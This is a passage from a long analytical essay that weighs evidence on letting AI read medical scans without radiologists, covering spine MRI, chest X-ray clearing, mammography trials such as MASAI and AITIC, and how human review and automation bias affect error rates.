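The original radiologists left out most of the important findings. In Jordan, nine radiologists with 10 to 30 years' experience had signed the reports, and six of the patients with unreported findings turned out to have cancer. Some radiologists may have noticed a finding and decided it wasn't worth mentioning, and the reviewers had the advantage of looking specifically for these problems. Even so, the radiologists here seem to have benefited closer to 3 to 13 patients per 1,000 than to 50.

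That is still better than Spine AI, which would report none. Over Singapore's 67,000 lumbar scans a year, it would come to between about 180 and 850 patients. Nakamura and colleagues are therefore right that equal accuracy at grading the spine doesn't justify removing the radiologist from the whole reading. Their argument is enough to reject the version of the proposal in which the program's report goes straight to the surgeon and nobody else examines the scan.

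It doesn't affect the automation of the measurements, and Nakamura and colleagues agree. They think the ideal use of Spine AI is to let it do the measuring while radiologists assess everything else. In terms of the seven steps of care, the program could take over marking out the spine and grading the narrowing, but not the whole radiological sub-loop. This is a smaller change than Muyskens and colleagues wanted, and it saves less, since a radiologist still has to open every scan.

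The Jordanian and Italian results also suggest a different remedy, which is to have a second program search the rest of the image. If radiologists overlook most of these findings, such a program might find more of them than radiologists do now. In 2024, Nakamura and colleagues doubted that anyone could build one soon.

### What general models can do now

Nakamura and colleagues considered three ways of building an AI that could handle a radiologist's range of tasks. Developers could combine single-task programs, but would need an impractical number of them. They could train a program to flag anything that looks different from a healthy body, but it couldn't identify the abnormality or judge how serious it was, and would cause a large number of needless referrals. Or they could rely on very large general models such as those behind ChatGPT. Nakamura and colleagues dismissed these because GPT-4V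 had scored no better on Japan's radiology board examination when it was given the images, and because GPT-4V and Gemini Pro had scored worse than random guessing on another set of radiology images.

The examination result no longer holds for the best models, and much of the evidence comes from the same group. Six of Nakamura's eight co-authors also worked on the study by Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*. They gave four models 327 questions from that examination, with the images and without. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% with them and 74.3% without. On the 2025 paper it scored 88%, while five radiologists who had just passed scored between 65% and 83%. (The radiologists reconstructed their answers three months later, partly from memory.)

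The team also gave the models images from other questions. Out of 94 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with no images and 65 with the wrong ones, so it was using the images. GPT-5.1 did not benefit significantly from the images.

A score of 74% without any images is a reason for caution about using examinations as evidence, because the wording of a question gives away a lot. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that most of the models it tested still offered a diagnosis, often the correct one, after the researchers removed the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore checked the models' reasoning as well as their answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.9% of the image questions correctly and identified the abnormality in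 88.4% of them.

A revised version of the RadLE test also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was almost level with the radiologists. The confidence score matters more for autonomous use because nobody is there to catch mistakes.

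Specialised models have also become broader. Mosaic's models cover 50 conditions on CT scans and X-rays. Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model That Can Draft Reports* (2026) that its model had scored 86.5 on a test from the UK radiologists' examination, where the pass mark was 73.2, and that the other models the company tested had failed.

So the 2024 claim that large models are far from accurate at reading images is out of date. The claim that no AI can replace a radiologist's whole reading of a lumbar MRI is harder to judge, because none of these tests required a model to search every image of a routine scan for a problem nobody had mentioned. Examination questions use images chosen because they show something, and Miki and colleagues point out that finding the important image among many normal ones is a separate skill.

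### Averages and groups of patients

A good average can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose that 1,000 people have stenosis, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and that radiologists find 90% of cases in both groups. An AI finds 95% in the majority and 60% in the minority. It meets the error condition because it finds 915 cases overall and the radiologists find 900. But it misses 40 cases in the minority group, compared with the radiologists' 10.

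The overall score of 78.2% that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 may similarly mask a difference in performance between languages. The model answered 89.9% of the English questions correctly and 68.1% of the Chinese ones. The two sets came from different sources, so the Chinese questions may just have been harder, but a hospital in Wuhan would still be unwise to rely on the average.

Muyskens and colleagues think that bias of this kind is unlikely in Spine AI. They argue that stenosis is common in all groups and carries no stigma or stereotype, and they point to the ethnic mix in the program's training data. The point about stigma is weak, because stigma can affect how a doctor treats a patient, but a program that measures the spinal canal makes errors for other reasons, such as anatomy that was rare in its training data. Muyskens and colleagues themselves cite research showing that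 the muscles around the spine differ by race, sex and age, which could cause such errors.

The mixed training data is a better reason for confidence, but showing that the program performs equally well for everyone would take a separate error rate for each group. The main test of Spine AI had 50 patients, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have contributed only five. Differences other than ethnicity matter too. The program's error rate is unknown for people with scoliosis or metal implants, because the developers excluded them.

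Measuring each group separately takes many patients. In a study of 100 stenosis patients from one group, for example, the AI and the radiologist might each find five cases that the other misses. They would be equally sensitive, but the confidence interval for the difference would run from −6.2 to +6.2 percentage points, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority margin of 5 points. Requiring proof of non-inferiority in every small group would therefore block nearly any program, but requiring it only on average could allow a program that misses 40% of cases in a minority group. A hospital needs a compromise, perhaps requiring formal proof for the larger groups and keeping the radiologist for any group in which the results look poor or there are too few patients to tell.

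### When the scans change

Even a thorough comparison covers only the patients, machines and methods it included. An AI learns which patterns in an image go with which diagnosis, and some of those patterns depend on the scanner or how a hospital takes its images. When these change, which is called dataset shift, the patterns may no longer predict the diagnosis.

An AI's error rate can rise when it moves to another hospital. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that a program for finding prostate cancer achieved an AUC of 89% on data from outside its development, meaning there was an 89% chance that it would score a random patient with cancer higher than a random patient without it. That is a good result, but Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, warns that an AI can match experts across countries and still have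 its performance collapse depending on the quality of a hospital's scans.

Shift also happens inside a single hospital. Nakamura and colleagues list as causes new equipment, revised scanning protocols, and small adjustments staff make for individual patients, such as someone who can't lie still. Nash and colleagues add changes in who the patients are and in how doctors define a disease. Radiologists have to adjust to these changes too, but they can usually see that the images look different and ask why. A program may keep producing grades in the same format, with no sign that more of them are wrong.

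An AI model can change or become unavailable after it has been tested. When Miki and colleagues ran extra checks in January 2026, they had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro, released only ten months earlier, because it was no longer available. They also note that makers can update such models without fully disclosing the changes. A hospital may therefore end up using a different version from the one it tested.

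An AI that matches radiologists in March may therefore not match them in December, so the hospital has to test it again whenever something important changes. Nakamura and colleagues describe a process in which the hospital decides what performance is acceptable, collects new scans from its own machines, has radiologists label them, and runs the AI on them. While radiologists still read every scan, much of this takes no extra work, because their reports can serve as a running comparison. Once they stop, the hospital has to pay radiologists to reread scans just for the test, and it needs some who are still skilled enough to set the standard.

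## What happens when AI reads scans without a human?

The best evidence for a hospital that wants to stop having radiologists read some scans would come from patients whose scans no radiologist read, but very little published research covers such patients. Many researchers run an AI on stored scans and work out what it would have decided. Others run it on new scans that radiologists are also reading, so a human can still catch the mistake if the AI wrongly clears a patient. In some trials, the AI decides how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one always does.

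All these designs can measure how often the AI misreads scans, but they can't show what happens to a patient when it misreads one that nobody else has looked at.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Most screening chest X-rays are normal, so an AI could save radiologists time by reporting the normal ones by itself and leaving the rest to them. A false alarm does little harm, because a radiologist would have read that X-ray anyway, although Nash and colleagues warn that a wrong flag may bias the radiologist's reading. A miss matters more, because no radiologist sees the abnormal X-ray.

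Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies of this task and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but they rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Five of the studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective, meaning that researchers collected results as new patients came in.

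The pooled specificity of 94.8% is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. The 11 studies cover 12 sets of films. The AI's specificity was 98% or higher in three sets and between 28% and 79% in the other nine. The median is about 71%, so 94.8% is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect. When Vasilev and colleagues left out the two studies with the best results, which had specificities of 100% and 98.3%, the pooled specificity unexpectedly rose to 97.5%.

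### How many cleared films were abnormal?

Sensitivity doesn't answer the question that matters most to a patient whose film the AI has cleared, which is how likely it is that the film was abnormal after all. If *p* is the prevalence of abnormal films, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

share of cleared films that are abnormal = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

With actual counts, this is the number of false negatives divided by the number of films the AI cleared. Three of the studies in the review show how much this proportion can vary. Plesner and colleagues tested an AI on films from Danish hospitals, AlJasmi and colleagues on films from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Subramanian and colleagues on films from India.

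| Study | Share of all films that were abnormal | Sensitivity | Films cleared | Abnormal films among them | Abnormal per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 72% | 99.1% | 130 | 10 | 77 |
| AlJasmi and colleagues | 1.5% | 96.2% | 936,252 | 749 | 0.8 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 0.3% | 66.7% | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 1.0 |

The AI with the highest sensitivity had by far the largest share of abnormal films among those it cleared. Of the 1,529 Danish patients, 1,100 had an abnormal film. The AI missed fewer than one in a hundred of these, but it still cleared ten abnormal films alongside only 120 normal ones. The AI in India missed a third of all abnormal films, but these misses were a tiny share of the films it cleared because it also cleared about a million normal ones. Abnormal films were so rare in India that clearing every film without looking would have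 missed only three per 1,000.

A hospital can't rely on a figure for the safety of an all-clear from a place with very different patients, because that figure depends on prevalence. If the Danish program kept its sensitivity and specificity at the visa centres, about 0.5 in every 1,000 films it cleared would be abnormal, which is slightly better than the program tested there, but it would clear far fewer films (28% instead of 71.5%). If the Indian program did the same at the Danish hospitals, 46% of the films it cleared would be abnormal.

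The counts need some caution. Vasilev and colleagues took them directly from the publication in only two of the 11 studies, including the Danish one, and reconstructed the rest from published percentages. The Danish program cleared 8.5% of films (130 of 1,529), not the 28% they report, which is the share of normal films it cleared. They also say that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays usually show some pathology, which makes 0.3% in India look too low. The reference reports there may have recorded only some kinds of abnormality, or missed many, in which case the true number of abnormal films among those cleared would be higher than 1,011.

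There is no settled definition of a normal chest X-ray. An old lung scar may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old without being normal. Nash and colleagues point out that researchers have defined normal differently, and they want the profession or a regulator to set one definition before any AI reports X-rays alone. They also note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and an AI given only the image may miss that.

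### The study with no false alarms

The review relies heavily on a Moscow study that Vasilev and colleagues describe as the only large one under real-world conditions. The AI processed 575,549 screening films and cleared 54.8% of them. It missed 290 abnormal films and, according to the review, raised no false alarms.

Zero false alarms among 315,201 normal films would mean that every film the AI flagged was abnormal, and therefore that 45% of people attending routine screening had an abnormal chest X-ray, more than twice the top of the usual range. It is more likely that every film the AI passed to radiologists was counted as abnormal, whatever they found, although this is a guess.

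We can at least check whether the guess is plausible. If only 10% of the films were really abnormal and the AI missed the same 290, its sensitivity would be 99.5%, almost unchanged, but its specificity would drop from 100% to 61%, well within the range of most other studies.

Vasilev is the first author of both the Moscow study and the review, and at least two other people worked on both. They were assessing their own work when they rated the study as having a low risk of bias. That doesn't make the study wrong, but an outside team might have asked about the missing false alarms.

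The most useful number from Moscow is the AI's miss rate among the films it cleared, which was 290 of 315,491, or 0.9 per 1,000. That is close to the results from India and the visa centres, but its accuracy depends on how well the cleared films were checked. The review names radiologists' reports as the reference standard, and it cites another Moscow study in which radiologists had a false-negative rate of 8.6%, so the true rate may be higher.

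Using radiologists' reports this way also means the 11 studies mostly measure how often an AI disagrees with a radiologist. They don't follow patients whose films went unread. So the evidence on chest X-rays supports the fairly specific claim that, in screening populations with few abnormal films, roughly one in 1,000 films cleared by an AI may turn out to be abnormal. The rate can be many times higher among hospital patients.

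### Breast screening with a radiologist still reading

Breast screening has better trials. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Researchers can also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a woman's clear screening result and before her next screening is due. These include cancers that screening missed, so counting them tests the screening without relying on a second expert's opinion of the image.

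The largest completed randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports its main result, based on 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Half had the usual double reading. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

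There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. But the ratio's confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial established only non-inferiority, because the upper end of the interval is just within its margin of a 20% increase.

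*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 5.0 in the group without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If every extra cancer had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen much more. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next round of screening, and finding them early may help those women. Others might never have caused illness. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Longer follow-up is needed to tell the two kinds apart, and it would also show whether fewer women die.

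The MASAI trial provides little evidence about removing humans, because a radiologist read every scan. It supports replacing one of two radiologists with AI for most women, but Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis, told reporters that it "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI".

The same limit applies to the biggest study outside a trial, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and hold a conference if either finds something suspicious. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. They detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, but those who chose to use it may have differed from those who didn't.

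### AI as the second reader in the UK

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct substitution in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using stored mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google AI. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, which were disagreements at one centre and every proposed recall at the other.

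The AI version was non-inferior to two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan, many of which nobody could have seen on it. The AI could not process scans from 8.7% of the women, including those with breast implants, so two humans would still have to read them. It also created work by raising the number of cases sent to arbitration from 3,449 to 5,283.

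Humans made the final decision whenever the AI and the first reader disagreed, so these results don't show how the AI would perform alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer by testing the same system on 115,973 past mammograms. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the programme had missed.

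The result suggests that this AI would meet the error condition if the alternative were one ordinary reader and the hospital accepted about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. However, a single reader is a weak comparison for a country where two people read each mammogram.

The researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores were distributed differently than on the old mammograms, so they had to reset the threshold above which it flags a scan. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a more extreme case from another British programme, where an AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold. Adjusting the threshold to local scans lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

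### Letting the AI clear mammograms alone

The AITIC trial, conducted in Córdoba, Spain, between 2022 and 2024, comes closest of any trial to removing the human. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. An AI called Transpara scored the scans of 31,301 women from 1 to 10. The strategy being tested treated scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without involving a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. For comparison, radiologists also did two separate readings of every scan without AI.

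| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that the AI cleared alone | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with about a third of the human work, but the gain in detection came from radiologists working with AI. The trial let the AI clear low-risk scans and gave radiologists AI support for the others. Clearing a scan can miss a cancer but can't detect one, so all the extra cancers were in scans that radiologists read.

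The AI missed 11 cancers in the 19,917 scans it cleared, or 0.6 per 1,000. These were among the 24 cancers that ordinary double reading found and the AI strategy missed. Radiologists using the AI read the scans with the other 13 and did not flag them. Letting the AI clear scans alone would avoid 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists would do with the time and how much a delayed diagnosis harms the woman.

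Judged only as a sorting tool, the AI did well. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, and the AI scored 241 of them (96%) high enough for radiologists to read. Double reading without AI found 198 (79%). However, the AI flagged 36% of all scans, whereas the radiologists recalled fewer than 5% of women. That many flags is acceptable when radiologists read the flagged scans before recalling anyone, but it would be too many if the AI decided whom to recall.

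Nine of the 11 lost cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammogram that images the breast in thin slices. Based on the workload figures in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,760 ordinary mammograms. That gives roughly 1.0 lost cancer per 1,000 cleared scans for tomosynthesis and 0.2 for ordinary mammograms, though with only 11 cases, the gap could be partly due to chance.

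In news reports, Allegretto writes that the recall rate was non-inferior, but OncoDaily writes that it wasn't. OncoDaily must be right if the margin it reports, a 5% relative increase, is correct, because the observed increase was 14.8%. The autonomous step can't have caused this increase, since it never recalls anyone.

### Cancers that nobody found

AITIC's design leaves some of the AI's mistakes uncounted. Every woman's scans went through both strategies, and she went for further tests if either one led to a recall. This protected the 11 women whose cancers the AI had cleared, but it also meant the trial couldn't compare interval cancers between the strategies. A cancer that the AI and the radiologists both missed would not appear in the table. Such cancers wouldn't count against the AI in a comparison with double reading, but an estimate of how safe its all-clear is should include them.

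Studies of stored scans give similar estimates of how many cancers are missed when AI clears scans without a human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis scans, in which sorting by AI would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Sossavi and colleagues include a Swedish simulation on 14,772 tomosynthesis scans. The AI cleared about half of them, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000, a loss of 4.8%. In AITIC, the AI cleared 11 of the 198 cancers (5.6%) that double reading found.

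An AI that clears between half and 70% of scans alone seems to miss about 3% to 6% of the cancers that two radiologists would have caught. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of AI sorting and found that it detected 2% more cancers on average than conventional reading. But that average includes MASAI, where radiologists read every scan, and programs that could also recall women directly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving scans unread by radiologists.

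The loss may be acceptable if AI support helps radiologists find more cancers among the remaining scans, as it did in Córdoba. But a hospital might keep that benefit and still have a radiologist look at the low-risk scans. MASAI did roughly this, and it saved 44% of the reading, compared with 64% in Córdoba.

### Could an AI read every mammogram?

A bolder option is to let the AI decide every case. The most favourable evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which an AI and two radiologists assessed the same 55,581 women. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as the two radiologists (4.43 versus 4.50 per 1,000 women) and recalled about half as many women (1.55% versus 2.93%).

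But two radiologists still read every scan, and human readers met as usual to discuss the cases where they and the AI disagreed. They probably rejected some of the AI's mistaken flags, so an AI working alone might recall more women. Sossavi and colleagues left AI-only results out of their pooled analysis because no clinic works that way.

Other studies of AI alone are less encouraging. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine of them and estimated a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that sensitivity, AI would miss about one cancer in four. Double reading had a similar sensitivity in MASAI, 73.8%, although studies that follow women for different lengths of time aren't strictly comparable. The difference in false alarms is larger. A specificity of 92.4% means 76 false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 15 in MASAI.

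Direct comparisons would be better, but there are few. Ciurescu and colleagues also pooled 14 studies that report an AUC, which measures how well the AI's scores separate women with cancer from women without it. Only three of the 14 give an AUC for radiologists on the same scans. The AI did better in two, with 84.0% against the radiologists' 81.4% and 80.0% against their 74.0%. In the third, from Western Australia, it did clearly worse, with 83.0% against 93.0%.

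The average AUC for AI was 89.0%, but results varied so much that a new screening programme could expect an AUC anywhere from 73.1% to 96.0%. The four European studies averaged 92.8%, and studies from outside Europe and North America averaged 84.0%. Ciurescu and colleagues caution against attributing this difference to geography, since the studies also used different products and methods. They found no sign that accuracy had improved between 2019 and 2025.

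A September 2026 review of 26 studies concludes that AI is ready to act as a second reader or to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. It notes that none of the studies proposes AI as the only reader. The review's search stopped at the end of 2025, so it misses MASAI's results on interval cancers and all of AITIC. Neither would overturn its conclusion about full replacement, because radiologists read every scan in MASAI and the riskiest third of scans under AITIC's AI strategy. However, AITIC strengthens the case for automating part of the work.

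### Larger trials under way

Britain plans a much larger test, called EDITH. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, with nearly 700,000 women and 30 sites. Five AI systems were to take part from that April, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. But an ethics committee approved the trial only in November 2025, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, which now gives the number of women as 660,000.

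EDITH compares three arrangements: an AI replaces the second reader, an AI sorts the scans, or two humans read them as usual. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to an arrangement, so each woman's scans are read in only one way. This avoids the main weakness of AITIC, in which human readers caught cancers that the AI had missed. If the sorting arm clears low-risk women without a human reading their scans, it could provide the missing evidence on what happens to them. If one radiologist still reads those scans, the trial will be closer to a British version of MASAI.

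Ciurescu and colleagues also list randomised trials of 150,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States that had enrolled participants but not yet reported results.

### Diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis

Autonomous reading has gone further in two tasks that require answering only one question about the image. The first is screening for diabetic eye disease. In the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise IDx-DR in 2018, the program assessed 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Humans looked at the same eyes in this trial too, because a specialist reading centre graded more detailed images to supply the correct answers. The program's specificity was 90.7% and its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one in eight people with disease that needed attention. A perfect specialist would have missed none, but many people with diabetes don't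 get their eyes examined at all.

The second is tuberculosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization accepted software in place of human readers for chest X-rays used to screen people aged 15 or over for the disease. A suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test, usually on sputum, so the software doesn't make the diagnosis. The laboratory can correct a false alarm within days, but not a miss, because people the software clears normally aren't tested.

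## Does a human check make the AI's result safer?

A human who checks an AI's result can correct its errors, but can also overturn results that were right. The error condition doesn't account for this because it compares the AI with human experts working without it. A hospital deciding whether to drop the check needs to compare the AI with a reviewer to the AI alone.

### When review lowers the number of errors

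Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. (In the aneurysm example *w* was a weight, but here it is a share of cases.) Some of the AI's errors survive the review and the reviewer adds some new ones, so

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than *e* only if

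ec > (1 − e)w

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. A human reviewer corrects 10 of those errors but also overturns about 15 (1.5%) of the 980 correct results. The hospital ends up with about 25 errors instead of 20.

The better the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to help, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct results to wrongly change. The table gives the largest *w* at which review doesn't increase the number of errors.

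| AI's error rate | Reviewer catches half of the errors | Reviewer catches a fifth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Counting errors isn't enough, though, if some do much more harm than others. Suppose 4 of the AI's 20 errors are missed tumours, the other 16 are slightly wrong grades, and a missed tumour does as much harm as 20 wrong grades. Each reviewer in the next table catches 10 errors and adds 15.

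| | Errors | Harm (in wrong grades) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 20 | 96 |
| Catches 4 missed tumours and 6 wrong grades, adds 15 wrong grades | 25 | 25 |
| Catches 10 wrong grades, adds 15 wrong grades | 25 | 101 |
| Catches 4 missed tumours and 6 wrong grades, but dismisses 4 tumours the AI had found and adds 11 wrong grades | 25 | 101 |

The first reviewer cuts the harm by about three quarters but raises the number of errors. The other two increase both. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch and which they add, as well as how many.

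### Overruling the AI on mammograms

We can test this with the London study of AI as a second reader, because Warren and colleagues measured performance before and after arbitration by human readers. The figures from before arbitration count a recall by either the AI or the first human reader, so they don't describe the AI alone.

Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but cut sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. Among the 45,602 women in the analysis, that works out to about 3,860 fewer false alarms and 117 more missed cancers. Total errors fell by about two thirds, but total harm fell only if a missed cancer is less than 33 times as harmful as a false alarm.

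The readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next screening three years later, and that screening found the other 52. So the human check removed much of the AI's apparent ability to spot cancers early.

But the readers had some reason to be sceptical. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had not marked the right place. In those cases, a reader could correctly see nothing suspicious at a spot the AI had marked and still miss the cancer. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still dismissed it.

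### Why reviewers miss the AI's mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers *c*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In the best known, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

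| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the radiologist corrected. The middle column gives *w*, the share of the AI's correct suggestions that the radiologist overturned, because a wrong grade after a correct suggestion means the radiologist overturned it. For the very experienced group, *w* is about 18%. With that group's values of *c* and *w*, review would reduce the number of errors only if the AI were wrong on more than 28% of mammograms.

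Hospitals should not plan around that number, because the AI was fake and wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient depended on the answers. A grade one step too high also counted as an error, though it may not matter much. Still, even the most experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study had few readers, and its test contained an unusually large number of AI errors. But a human check matters most when the AI misses a cancer, and a reader who looks less carefully where the AI has marked nothing is unlikely to find it.

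Training may not solve the problem. Another trial gave language-model advice to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of six cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the wrong advice lowered these physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any.

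Experience protected readers better against the AI's false alarms in a small study of brain aneurysms, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

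Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. The same reviewer may therefore accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones.

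### Doctors with AI against AI alone

A larger body of research compares people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main results as effect sizes, which express differences in standard deviations:

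- Combinations beat humans alone by 0.64.
- They did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23.
- Where humans were better than the AI, the combination beat the humans by 0.46.
- Where the AI was better than humans, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

If the last result holds for medical reviewers, it is a reason against keeping the human check once an AI has met the error condition. The AI would then be at least as good as the experts, and wherever it was better, adding an expert would make performance worse on average.

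Most of these experiments predate the language models doctors now use, and newer clinical trials are less discouraging. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. GPT-4 barely helped them, although it did very well by itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the physicians hadn't known how to use it. They built a version that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's, listed the differences and commented on both. Seventy physicians worked through up to six cases each.

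| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI answers first), 82% (doctor answers first) | 87% to 90% |

(Both rows are scores for diagnostic reasoning. The summary of the Everett trial gives the AI's score as 90% and the results section gives 87%.)

The group in the Everett trial that saw the AI's answer before deciding is the closest to a human check. These doctors scored slightly lower than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because the AI's score came from only 30 answers.

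*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found that AI helped physicians. Across 260 simulated consultations, their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. This is evidence that AI improves doctors' diagnoses, but it doesn't show that having a doctor check the AI makes its diagnoses more accurate.

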